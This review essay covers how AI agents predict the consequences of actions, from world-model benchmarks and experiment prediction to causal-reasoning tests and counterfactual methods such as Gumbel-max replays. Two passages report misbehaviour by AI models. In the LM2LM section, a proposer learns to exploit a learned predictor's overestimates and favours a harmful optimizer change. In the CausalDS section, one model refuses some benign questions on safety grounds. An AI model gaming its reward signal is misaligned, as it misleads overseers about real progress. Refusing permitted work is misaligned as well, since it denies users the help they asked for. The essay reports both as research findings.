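The simplest way to get a prediction from a language model is to describe the environment, the actions so far and the proposed next action, and ask what will happen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, tests this with 2,170 cases from computer terminals, software projects, web searches, phone apps and other environments. Another language model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it out of 100. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 57.8. Web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 38, because its results depend on pages that change constantly.

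The team also trained two models specifically to predict responses, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The larger model's score rose from 54.7 to 58.7, only slightly above GPT-5.4's, and the smaller model's rose from 47.7 to 56.4.

They then tested whether this training would change how a model behaves as an agent. In one task, an email server was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. Before the training, the model wrongly expected new routing rules to fix this, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject the recipients before checking those rules, so it changed the recipient settings instead. Across a set of terminal tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

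These percentages cover only the turns in which the model made an explicit prediction. The two versions chose their own actions, so their predictions may have differed in difficulty. More importantly, the researchers could check a prediction only if the model went on to take the action. If it dropped a command because it predicted the command would fail, they couldn't tell whether it was right. The 78.3% therefore doesn't measure the model's accuracy on actions it rejects.

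### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

After this training, the Qwen team's model also did better on seven agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The team attributes these gains to better prediction, but comparing the model before and after training cannot rule out that the training helped in some other way.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested for such effects in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They trained three versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing only the reward. The first version earned more reward the closer its prediction was to the true next observation. The second was rewarded for predicting a real observation from an unrelated moment instead, so it learned false consequences. The third version's rewards came from coin flips. The table shows the results in ALFWorld,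 a text game about household chores, when the prompt listed the allowed actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Training on false consequences made the model's predictions much worse but tripled its success rate. Training on coin flips raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points, compared with 26 for training on true consequences. One likely reason is that the untrained model was bad at giving commands and failed to carry out any action in 63% of its steps, compared with 14% to 20% for the three trained versions. The trained versions also repeated themselves less and more often weighed alternative actions.

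When the prompt did not list the allowed actions, the version trained on true observations succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with 14% to 15% for the other two. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in ScienceWorld, a game about science experiments, but those results are weak evidence because no version succeeded in more than 2% of single attempts.

A stronger agent that rarely gives invalid commands would gain less from these side effects, and accurate predictions might matter more to it. But without similar controls, we cannot tell how much of the improvement in *Qwen-AgentWorld* came from better prediction.

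Predictions clearly helped in an experiment where the agent had to use them to choose its actions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed four actions at each step of ALFWorld. A second copy of the model, trained as a world model, predicted what the agent would see after each one. A value function then estimated the chance of eventual success from each predicted state, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate. It completed 66.4% of 274 games, compared with 56.9% when it took whichever action it had proposed most often. It completed 70.4% when the researchers tried every proposed action in a copy of the game and valued the real results.

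The world model had favourable data in this test, because 44% of its training examples showed the results of actions that the agent had proposed but not chosen. Its predictions exactly matched the real text for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen. The match rate was only 26% for observations that revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed drawer, because reasoning can't determine what those objects are before the agent sees them.

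Gao and colleagues also trained the agent to prefer the actions with the best predicted results. Its success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%, whereas the same amount of training on the actions it proposed most often left the rate at 56.9%. So in this experiment, the gain came from the content of the predictions. The audit by Che and colleagues did not require an agent to compare the predicted results of several actions, which may be why accurate predictions helped it so little.

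### Predicting experiments before running them

Predictions are especially useful when trying an action takes a lot of time or money. An AI research agent needs only seconds to suggest a change to how a model is trained, but testing the change may take many hours on expensive chips.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,653 real experiments to test whether language models can predict how much a proposed change will help. Scores show how well the predicted ranking of the changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Given only a description of each experiment, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five research settings. It averaged 0.77 when the prompt also contained results of earlier experiments in the same setting.

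In one setting where Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, past results improved scores far more than extra reasoning did. The worst model given past results scored 0.64, higher than the best model without them (0.62). Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its score from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past results at the lowest effort raised the score to 0.89.

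Results from other settings also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73. A nearest-neighbour method given the same results scored only 0.36, because the same change can have different effects in different settings. For example, switching to a training method called Muon had usually helped elsewhere, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a system called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted almost exactly how much worse, without seeing any past results.

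A model can also learn from past results through training. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the logs of about 497,000 machine learning programs. Given a new program, the model predicts what the program would print if run, including any error message and the final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models that had no such training. All the new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training programs, which made prediction easier. For example, guessing the typical score for the task would have been within 5% of the real score 55% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained model.

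Agents that used these predictions to choose among candidate programs found better solutions on average than an agent without them. Ko and colleagues had the agent run the chosen program when the model's confidence was low, and run any program predicted to set a new best score, however confident the model was. The second rule guards against a planner's tendency to pick options that its model overestimates.

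That tendency is stronger when training rewards an agent for scoring well in the model's predictions. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose improvements to other models. The researchers estimated that running every proposal could have cost over $16 million, so they gave GPT-6 Sol 100 real results in its prompt, had it predict the gain from each proposal, and rewarded the proposer based on those predictions.

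At first, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. After 128 training steps, it did so only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. The proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposals that the predictor overrated. For instance, the predictor predicted that a harmful change to Nanochat's optimizer, the procedure that updates the model's parameters, would be a clear improvement. The share of Nanochat proposals that used this change grew from 30% to 79%.

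Lin and colleagues' remedy, LM2LM, periodically pauses training, runs some of the proposals the predictor rates highest, and adds the real results to the predictor's prompt. With these corrections, the predictor's accuracy never fell below 61%, and the harmful change dropped to 8% of Nanochat proposals after the first correction. The main experiment took only 200 real runs, including the original 100.

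Running the highest-rated proposals during training, as LM2LM does, produced larger gains than running the same number of randomly chosen ones. On new tasks for standard language models, the average gain was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text with LM2LM and 10.8 with random choice. Running the highest-rated proposals tests the predictions that training is about to use, so it catches the overestimates that would do the most damage.

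### Testing alternatives instead of predicting them

An agent that can copy or reset its situation can try an alternative action instead of predicting its outcome. *CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) applies this to tasks such as repairing code, proving theorems and querying databases. After an action fails, the system makes up to four small edits to it and runs each edited version from a copy of the original state. For example, if the agent is asked for everyone aged at least 18 but its query uses "age > 18", the system might try "age >= 18" on the same database and find that it gives the right answer.

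Holland's fundamental problem does not arise here because the database can receive both queries under identical conditions. This requires restoring the relevant state exactly, which is possible for a database but not for a patient.

The system then stores the correction with the conditions under which it applies, and a separate learned program decides when to use it on later tasks. With the model gpt-oss-120b, this raised scores by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. Individual scores appear to be noisy, since a control method that only generated extra candidates sometimes scored about 10 points lower than the plain agent.

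Pu and colleagues verified each correction only in the state where they tested it, so a system that reuses one elsewhere again relies on a belief about whether an untried action will help. For example, changing ">" to ">=" would introduce an error if a later request asked for people strictly over 18.

### Familiar facts and unfamiliar mechanisms

A language model may correctly predict an action's effect because it has read about that effect, or because it can work it out from a description of the mechanism. Only the second ability helps with a mechanism that nobody has written about.

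*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on findings from policy research. How often researchers had cited a finding did not significantly predict whether the models got it right. Citations are only a rough guide to how often a finding appears in training text, so recall may still have played a part, but the models did not just look up well-known results. They tended to fail when a finding conflicted with common expectations. In a famous experiment, for example, daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The models were right about this case only 39% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but by only about 5 when the finding was counter-intuitive.

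Researchers often test formal causal reasoning with CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Each question describes a causal graph, usually gives some probabilities, and asks for a yes or no. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5 answers 94.7% correctly. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, gave several reasons to doubt that this reflects causal reasoning:

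- A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as certain words and which of two numbers was larger, reached 87% after training on CLadder questions.
- In many questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer. (The same shortcut would have failed in the server example.)
- Deleting the description of the causal graph and the background lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points.
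- With all the probabilities deleted, accuracy was still well above chance.

Some of that remaining accuracy is legitimate, because in some graphs the action cannot affect the outcome, whatever the numbers are. Still, the results show that a high score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning, especially for models that may have seen its questions in training.

Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, asking for one-word answers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even with reasoning turned on. But the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%, so CounterBench seems to contain surface patterns too. These scores may reflect the questions and the prompt as much as the models.

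The strongest evidence from 2026 comes from tests that invent a new mechanism for each question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates random structural causal models and turns each one into a story with a table of data. Agents can write and run code to analyse the data. Some questions are about effects that are not identifiable, and the correct response is to abstain. There is a realistic exam and a hard exam, and the hard exam concentrates on interventions, counterfactual quantities and whether an effect is identifiable. The table shows the share of correct responses to questions with an exact answer, including those where the correct response was to abstain.

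| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

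The realistic exam had only about 35 such questions, so small differences there mean little. Claude Fable 5.1 also lost marks on it by refusing some questions on safety grounds. When the researchers compiled the hard exam, they left out stories that triggered such refusals.

Recall cannot easily explain these scores, because the mechanisms were new and the results stayed stable when only the story and variable names changed. GPT-6 Astra, at least, can reason reliably about many mechanisms it has never encountered.

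Every model could read the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Working out a mechanism from data is harder. In *CausaLab* (2026), agents studied measurements from a simulated laboratory governed by a random hidden mechanism. With six variables and no experiments allowed, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the outcome correctly in 92% of tasks, but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for identifying which variables affect others. An agent that predicts outcomes well may therefore still be wrong about what an action would change. Agents recovered the mechanisms more accurately when they could experiment as well as observe. Stopping the investigation too early was a major weakness, and making agents check their hypotheses for consistency reduced it.

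In CausalDS, the most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. Because the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, it can be used to narrow the range of possible values for the average effect of irrigating, but calculating a single value requires further assumptions.

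Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The agents also gave ranges that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time but contained it less often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred close to the right value but too narrow.

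## What would have happened in this particular case?

After a failure, an agent or its developers may want to know whether a different action would have prevented it. The answer can help people do better next time. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a study of the reports that pilots wrote after near-accidents. A pilot who concludes that they would not have tried to land had they understood the controller may decide to repeat every instruction back in future. Nobody can look up the answer to a question like this, so an agent needs a method for working it out.

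### Infer the noise, replace the action, recompute

A structural causal model answers a hindsight question by keeping the noise of the actual case and changing only the action. Suppose this equation describes the queue of requests at a server:

queue a minute later = 1.1 × queue now − 20 × A + U

A is 1 if the software runs a spare machine and 0 if it does not. U is the noise term, which averages zero and stands for unexpected changes in demand. The queue was 100, the software did not run the machine, and a minute later the queue was 120. Three steps give the queue that the machine would have left:

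1. Infer the noise. Without the machine, the equation gives 110 + U, so U must have been 10.
2. Replace the action. Set A to 1 and change nothing else.
3. Recompute. The queue would have been 110 − 20 + 10 = 100.

Before the action, the best prediction for the queue with the machine was 90. The answer in hindsight is higher because that minute was unusually busy. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction. He named his theory of counterfactuals "structural" after the structural equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

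The observed outcome often narrows down the noise without determining its exact value, which is why the answer for the clinic patient who did not recover under treatment 1 was a probability of one third. *CAFE* (2026) gives conditions under which unlimited data and a known causal graph leave only one possible outcome for each individual case. These conditions include continuous equations and noise terms with finite averages.

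### Why perfect experiments may not be enough

These calculations assume that we know the equations. Experiments can reveal how often each outcome follows each action, but many sets of equations can produce the same frequencies.

Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. In one model, Y = U, so the action A has no effect. In another, Y = U XOR A, so Y is 1 when exactly one of U and A is 1.

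| U | Y = U, action 0 | Y = U, action 1 | Y = U XOR A, action 0 | Y = U XOR A, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, each action leads to success (Y = 1) half the time, so an experimenter who assigned the actions at random to a billion cases could not tell the models apart. If a case succeeded under action 0, then U was 1, and it would certainly have succeeded under action 1 too according to the first model, but certainly have failed according to the second. A third model, with a separate coin for each action, gives a 50% chance of success under action 1.

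The answer of 100 for the queue depended on a similar assumption, that running the machine would not change U. If U is equally likely to be positive or negative, experiments would give the same results even if running the machine reversed the sign of U. In that case, the queue would have been 110 − 20 − 10 = 80.

An agent facing a new case with a new coin toss can ignore this problem, because the chance of success is the same under all the coin models. Which model is right matters for a later choice only if the same noise will act again, such as when U is a lasting trait of a patient who will return. In that case, giving the patient the other treatment would show which model is right.

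### How far the data can narrow the answer

Experiments still rule out some answers. Suppose that 50% of cases succeed under action 0 and 90% succeed under action 1, and that one randomly assigned case succeeded under action 0. Out of 100 cases, 50 would succeed under action 0 and 10 would fail under action 1. If all 10 are among the 50, then 40 of the 50 would succeed under both actions. If none are, all 50 would. So the case would have succeeded under action 1 with a probability between 80% and 100%.

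In general, if the success rates are p₀ and p₁, the limits are

lowest = (p₀ + p₁ − 1) ÷ p₀, or 0 if that is negative

highest = p₁ ÷ p₀, or 1 if that is greater than 1

For the coin, both rates are 50%, so the limits are 0 and 1, and the experiments can't narrow down what would have happened in the individual case. The limits are close together when the other action almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

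Records of ordinary behaviour can narrow the range further. In the clinic, the physicians gave treatment 1 to 80% of patients, and a quarter of those patients recovered. So 20% of all patients received treatment 1 and recovered, and 60% received it and did not recover. The remaining 20% received treatment 0, and none of them recovered. Suppose an experiment also shows that 40% of all patients would recover with treatment 0. That 40% must all come from the patients who received treatment 1, and at most 20% can come from those who recovered. Between 20% and 40% of all patients therefore received treatment 1, did not recover, and would have recovered with treatment 0. Dividing by 60% gives a probability between one third and two thirds that a patient who did not recover with treatment 1 would have recovered with treatment 0.

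If we also know that treatment 0 would cure everyone whom treatment 1 cures, the answer must be the lowest figure, one third, as in the structural model. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the narrowest possible limits for questions of this kind. They showed that combining experiments with records narrows the limits, and that an assumption like the one about treatment 0 can reduce them to a single value.

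Balke and Pearl (1994) had earlier shown in *Counterfactual Probabilities* how to compute such limits by searching over all the ways individuals might respond to an action. They applied the method to trials in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment, and to lawsuits over harmful products, where a court may need to know whether an injury would have happened anyway. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) continue this work. The second paper uses partial knowledge of which variables affect which to rule out more of the possible answers. An agent with a prior over the remaining causal models could also average their answers.

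### Replaying a sequence of decisions

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, each step has its own noise term. Suppose that in the second minute the queue went from 120 to 127, again without the spare machine. The equation gives 132 + U, so U was −5. If the software had run the machine in the first minute only, the queue would have been 100 after one minute and 110 − 5 = 105 after two. The replay uses the noise from the real episode at every step, even when the replayed queue length differs from the real one.

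If the model is correct, the average result of many such replays equals the ordinary forecast of how well the new policy would do. We can therefore use the replays to break down a policy's expected advantage into gains and losses in particular past cases.

In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2019) used replays to train agents. An agent that practises inside a world model usually faces situations the model has generated, which may be unrealistic. In their method, counterfactually guided policy search, the agent practises in situations inferred from real episodes. They compare this to a woman who chose between two job offers and has since learned more about both companies. She can reconsider her choice using what she knows about them, without imagining what companies are generally like.

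The method was tested on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the test version, each square of the 10-by-10 grid appeared empty 90% of the time, whatever it contained. A program had to infer the starting layout from up to 50 steps of play.

When the program generated layouts without using any real play, many were unsolvable, and the estimates of how well three existing policies would perform were badly wrong. The estimates improved as the program used more steps from each real episode, and were accurate when it used all 50. Importance weighting had a relative error of more than 80% for all three policies because the recorded moves were random, unlike the policies' moves.

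Agents trained on inferred layouts also learned to play better than agents trained on generated ones, including those generated from the first observation. The agents trained on inferred layouts outperformed a standard agent that learned from the same amount of real play without a model, but that agent had to learn the rules as well.

Sokoban is a favourable case for hindsight because the result of a move is never random. The starting layout and the rules determine what any other moves would have led to. Buesing and colleagues gave the program those rules and, during its training, the true layouts. They warn that a program that infers the situation badly may attribute bad luck to the agent's actions, and so overestimate how well other actions would have turned out.

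### Choosing a mechanism for random outcomes

If the results of actions are random, knowing their probabilities is not enough to replay an episode. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates this with an action that can lead to four states. The states have these probabilities under that action and an alternative:

| Next state | Action taken | Alternative action |
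|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Suppose state 2 occurred. Oberst and Sontag describe two mechanisms that produce exactly these probabilities. The alternative would have led to state 3 under one mechanism and to state 4 under the other. State 3 seems an odd answer, because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

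They proposed an assumption called counterfactual stability, which excludes such answers. It allows the outcome to change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of i. In the example, the factors are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the outcome could have stayed at 2 or changed to 4, but not to 3.

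The Gumbel-max model is a mechanism that satisfies this assumption. It gives each possible outcome j a score:

score = log(probability of j under the action) + g_j

The outcome with the highest score occurs. Each g_j is an independent noise term, equal to −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This form makes each outcome occur with exactly its intended probability. To answer a hindsight question, a program can draw the noise terms many times and keep only the draws that produce the observed outcome. It then substitutes the probabilities for the alternative action and counts how often each outcome has the highest score.

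In the example with success rates of 50% under action 0 and 90% under action 1, stability implies that the case that succeeded under action 0 would certainly have succeeded under action 1. This is the top of the range from 80% to 100%. Stability also excludes the XOR model of the coin, although no experiment could give a reason to exclude that model.

The assumption can be false. The drug in the earlier example, which helps patients with a natural resistance and harms everyone else, makes survival less likely overall. Stability would therefore imply that the drug saves nobody, but it saves some resistant patients.

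Oberst and Sontag tested the Gumbel-max model on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They generated records of 1,000 patients treated under a nearly optimal policy, then removed each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. They used the remaining data to learn a model of how patients respond to treatment, and used that model to find a new policy. The new policy was much worse than the old one, but importance weighting, ordinary simulation with the learned model, and replays of past episodes all indicated that it was better.

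The replays had the same faults as the model behind them, but they gave reviewers something specific to check. About 10% of all the patients had died but, according to the replays, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model did not include glucose, and it had learned that patients whose other vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops. A physician with the patient's full chart could have noticed the mistake.

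### Limits that hold for many mechanisms

A program can look for conclusions that hold under every mechanism that fits the data, instead of choosing one mechanism. There are too many of these mechanisms to list. For each value of the noise, a mechanism assigns a next state to every combination of state and action. With only ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments, and a mechanism can give each of them any probability.

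*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for calculating the limits directly in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. With no further assumptions, the formulas are the same as those for success rates. But the resulting ranges can be wide, and over a long sequence they may leave almost every outcome possible.

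Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability together with a condition that they call counterfactual monotonicity. It has two parts:

- Having observed an outcome cannot make it less likely under an alternative.
- If another outcome was possible but did not occur, this cannot make it more likely under an alternative.

They give an example in which the Gumbel-max model breaks the second part. From the agent's actual state, the next state is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and state 1 occurred. From a different starting state, the next state is 0 with probability 40% or 2 with probability 60%. The Gumbel-max model raises the 60% to 65%, even though state 2 could have occurred in the real case and did not.

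The two assumptions together imply that the probabilities stay at exactly 40% and 60%. Without them, either probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. The assumptions usually mattered less in the five simulated environments that Lally and colleagues tested. With them, the average width of the ranges fell from 0.65 to 0.55 in the environment with the widest ranges, and from 0.140 to 0.138 in a simulation of sepsis.

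Calculating these limits requires knowing the probabilities, but in practice a program estimates them from a finite number of records. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the formulas to allow for errors in these estimates. Suppose the program can tell from the records only that the success rate is between 45% and 55% under action 0 and between 85% and 95% under action 1. Without further assumptions, the least favourable combination, 45% and 85%, gives a lower limit of (0.45 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.45, or 67%, instead of 80%. If the estimated ranges contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence and the assumptions hold, the hindsight limits are valid with at least 90% confidence.

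The researchers tested these limits in GridWorld, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. They used episodes from a poor policy to estimate how well the best policy would have done. The best policy's true average reward was 333.

| Episodes used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
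| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| True probabilities supplied | 249 | 387 |

More data narrowed the range, but even with the true probabilities it was 138 wide, because the mechanism was unknown. The limits contained the true average in every row, but this checks only the average. A method based on the wrong mechanism could pass this check and still be wrong about every individual episode, just as the two coin models agree on the overall success rate.

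Lally and colleagues also used the limits to find the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to be sure of a better expected result. In one GridWorld episode, the agent had walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most replays, but it would never have reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in more than 60% of replays. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes the agent needed to be sure of the result.

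The next table shows the average reward if the true mechanism were the least favourable one within the limits. Both methods chose their actions using probabilities estimated from 100,000 episodes.

| Environment | Using the limits | Using the Gumbel-max model |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, less predictable | −22 | −57 |
| Frozen Lake | 35 | −5 |
| Aircraft | −25 | −78 |

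This comparison favours the method that uses the limits, because that method looks for the actions with the best worst-case result. The 2025 experiments also measured average rewards. By that measure, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better, for example when replaying a sepsis case that had ended in disaster, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

The limits cover every mechanism that satisfies stability and monotonicity, but the true mechanism might violate these assumptions. A user who doubts them can drop them and accept wider ranges. The method also requires that the program has access to the full state and that no hidden confounder affected the recorded actions, so it could not handle the clinic's records. Lally and colleagues list hidden confounders, partly observed states and continuous variables as future work.

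### What would a language-model agent have done?

If an agent had taken a different action early on, it would have faced different situations later and might have acted differently in them. Replaying the episode with that change therefore requires predicting the agent's later actions too. For an agent built on a language model, this means predicting what text the model would have written.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampler picks one at random according to these probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) treats the sampler as a Gumbel-max model. Suppose token A had a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the sampler picked A. If a different prompt would have changed the probabilities to 70% and 30%, stability implies that the sampler would still have picked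 A.

Developers don't have to guess a sampler's mechanism, because they can build it to work in this way and save the random numbers it uses. They can then calculate exactly what the program would have written. But the same token can mean different things in different situations, so the result may not be what they wanted to know.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that meets a bear in a text game. The agent can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it types "2". What would it have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two options are cautious? Replaying the tokens makes "2" more likely, so the agent would become more likely to face the lion because it hid from the bear.

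Pona and colleagues instead apply the three steps to the meaning of the action. First, they infer the noise that led the agent to choose a cautious action. Next, they use that noise to predict whether it would be cautious in the new situation. Finally, they convert the predicted meaning back into an action:

P(action | meaning) = P(meaning | action) × P(action) ÷ P(meaning)

Suppose the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. If the second step predicts caution with certainty, option 2 is ruled out. Dividing the other two probabilities by their total of 50% gives 60% for option 1 and 40% for option 3. The method needs only samples of the model's output, not access to its internal workings. The meanings can come from expert-written labels or from categories proposed by another language model.

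In one test, the researchers altered the internals of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so that it would write biographies of women instead of men. They wanted to see what each biography would have said with only this difference. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of 250 biographies when they replayed the tokens, and in 4% when they worked with professions as the meanings. In another test, they replaced the last word or part-word of a prompt and compared the emotion expressed in the continuation. For GPT-2 XL, the emotion changed in 32% of cases with tokens and 2% with meanings. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 37% and 5%.

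These results show that the method preserves the chosen meaning, as Pona and colleagues designed it to do, but not that the meaning would have stayed the same, since a different prompt might well have led the model to express a different emotion. The answer also depends on which meaning the user picks. An agent that hid from a bear may be cautious in general or only afraid of bears, and the two descriptions imply different behaviour towards a lion.

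## How does a Bayesian learner weigh rival causal models?

Several causal models can fit the same data but predict different outcomes for an action that nobody took. A Bayesian learner can average these predictions, giving more weight to the more probable models, instead of picking one model. It can do this because each causal model covers every action. The Bayesian agents that Di Tillio and colleagues described had no beliefs about what might have been, because each of their hypotheses covered a single history.

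### Averaging over models

Given data D, the belief that action a would lead to outcome y is

P(y | do(a), D) = sum over models M of P(M | D) × P(y | do(a), M)

The last term is model M's own prediction, after the action a has replaced one of its equations. P(M | D) is the posterior probability of the model, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(M | D) ∝ P(M) × P(D | M)

P(M) is the prior probability of model M, and P(D | M) is the probability that M would have produced the data D. To answer a hindsight question, the learner takes each model in turn, infers the noise, replaces the action and recomputes the outcome. It then averages the results in the same way.

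The sum usually has far too many terms to calculate. A model combines a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, with equations and noise distributions. There are 3 graphs without cycles for two variables, 25 for three, 29,281 for five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. To weigh a single graph, the learner must also average P(D | M) over all the equations that the graph allows. *CAFE* notes that these averages generally have no exact formula when the equations are flexible and nonlinear.

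### Two models that no records can separate

Suppose T is the dose of a drug and Y is the severity of a patient's symptoms. Both follow a normal distribution, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Perhaps the drug makes symptoms worse:

Y = 0.6 × T + U

Or perhaps physicians give higher doses to sicker patients:

T = 0.6 × Y + U

In each model, U is normal noise with a variance of 0.64. One patient has T = 1 and Y = 1. If this patient had received the average dose, T = 0, the severity would have been 0.4 under the first model, because U must have been 0.4. Under the second model, the severity would still have been 1, because the dose has no effect on it.

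The two models produce the same distribution of records, so P(D | M) is the same for both, however many patients the records cover. If the priors are equal, the learner keeps half its belief on 0.4 and half on 1. The average is 0.7, which neither model predicts, so the average alone would misrepresent the belief.

The learner does not know the figure of 0.6 in advance, so it has a prior over possible strengths for each causal direction. The two directions keep equal weight only if these priors are the same with dose and severity swapped. If the first direction's prior makes a correlation near 0.6 twice as likely as the second's does, the weights will approach two thirds and one third as the records grow, even though the records cannot distinguish the two directions. Adding models also changes the belief. A hidden cause of both dose and severity could produce the same records, and the severity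 would again stay at 1. With equal weight on all three explanations, the learner would put two thirds of its belief on a severity of 1.

An experiment can help distinguish the two original models. If someone picks a patient at random and sets the dose to 2, the first model predicts a severity of about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8, while the second predicts about 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

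| Result of the experiment | Probability that the dose affects severity | Average belief about the first patient's severity at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 0.70 |
| Severity of 1.2 | 72% | 0.57 |
| Severity of 0 | 29% | 0.83 |

One patient gives only moderate evidence because the predictions overlap. If the first model is true, each such experiment typically doubles the odds in its favour, so ten of them would raise the odds to about 2,000 to 1. The answer of 0.4 would still depend on assuming that U stays the same when the dose changes, which these experiments do not test.

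A learner can sometimes tell from records, without an experiment, whether T causes Y or Y causes T, if the noise is not normally distributed. Suppose T is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y equals T plus noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. For any value of T, the possible values of Y cover a range of 0.2. But when Y is 0.5, T can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and when Y is 1.05, T must be between 0.95 and 1. No equation that computes T from Y and adds independent noise can reproduce this pattern. The learner can therefore rule out that Y causes T, but only if it assumes that noise is added to the effect and is independent of the cause.

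### Training a network to do the averaging

A prior-data fitted network learns to approximate the average from simulations. It is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a causal model at random from the prior.
2. Use the model to generate a set of ordinary records.
3. Set the action in the same model and generate the outcome.
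4. Give the network the records and the action, and adjust its parameters so that it gives the generated outcome a higher probability.

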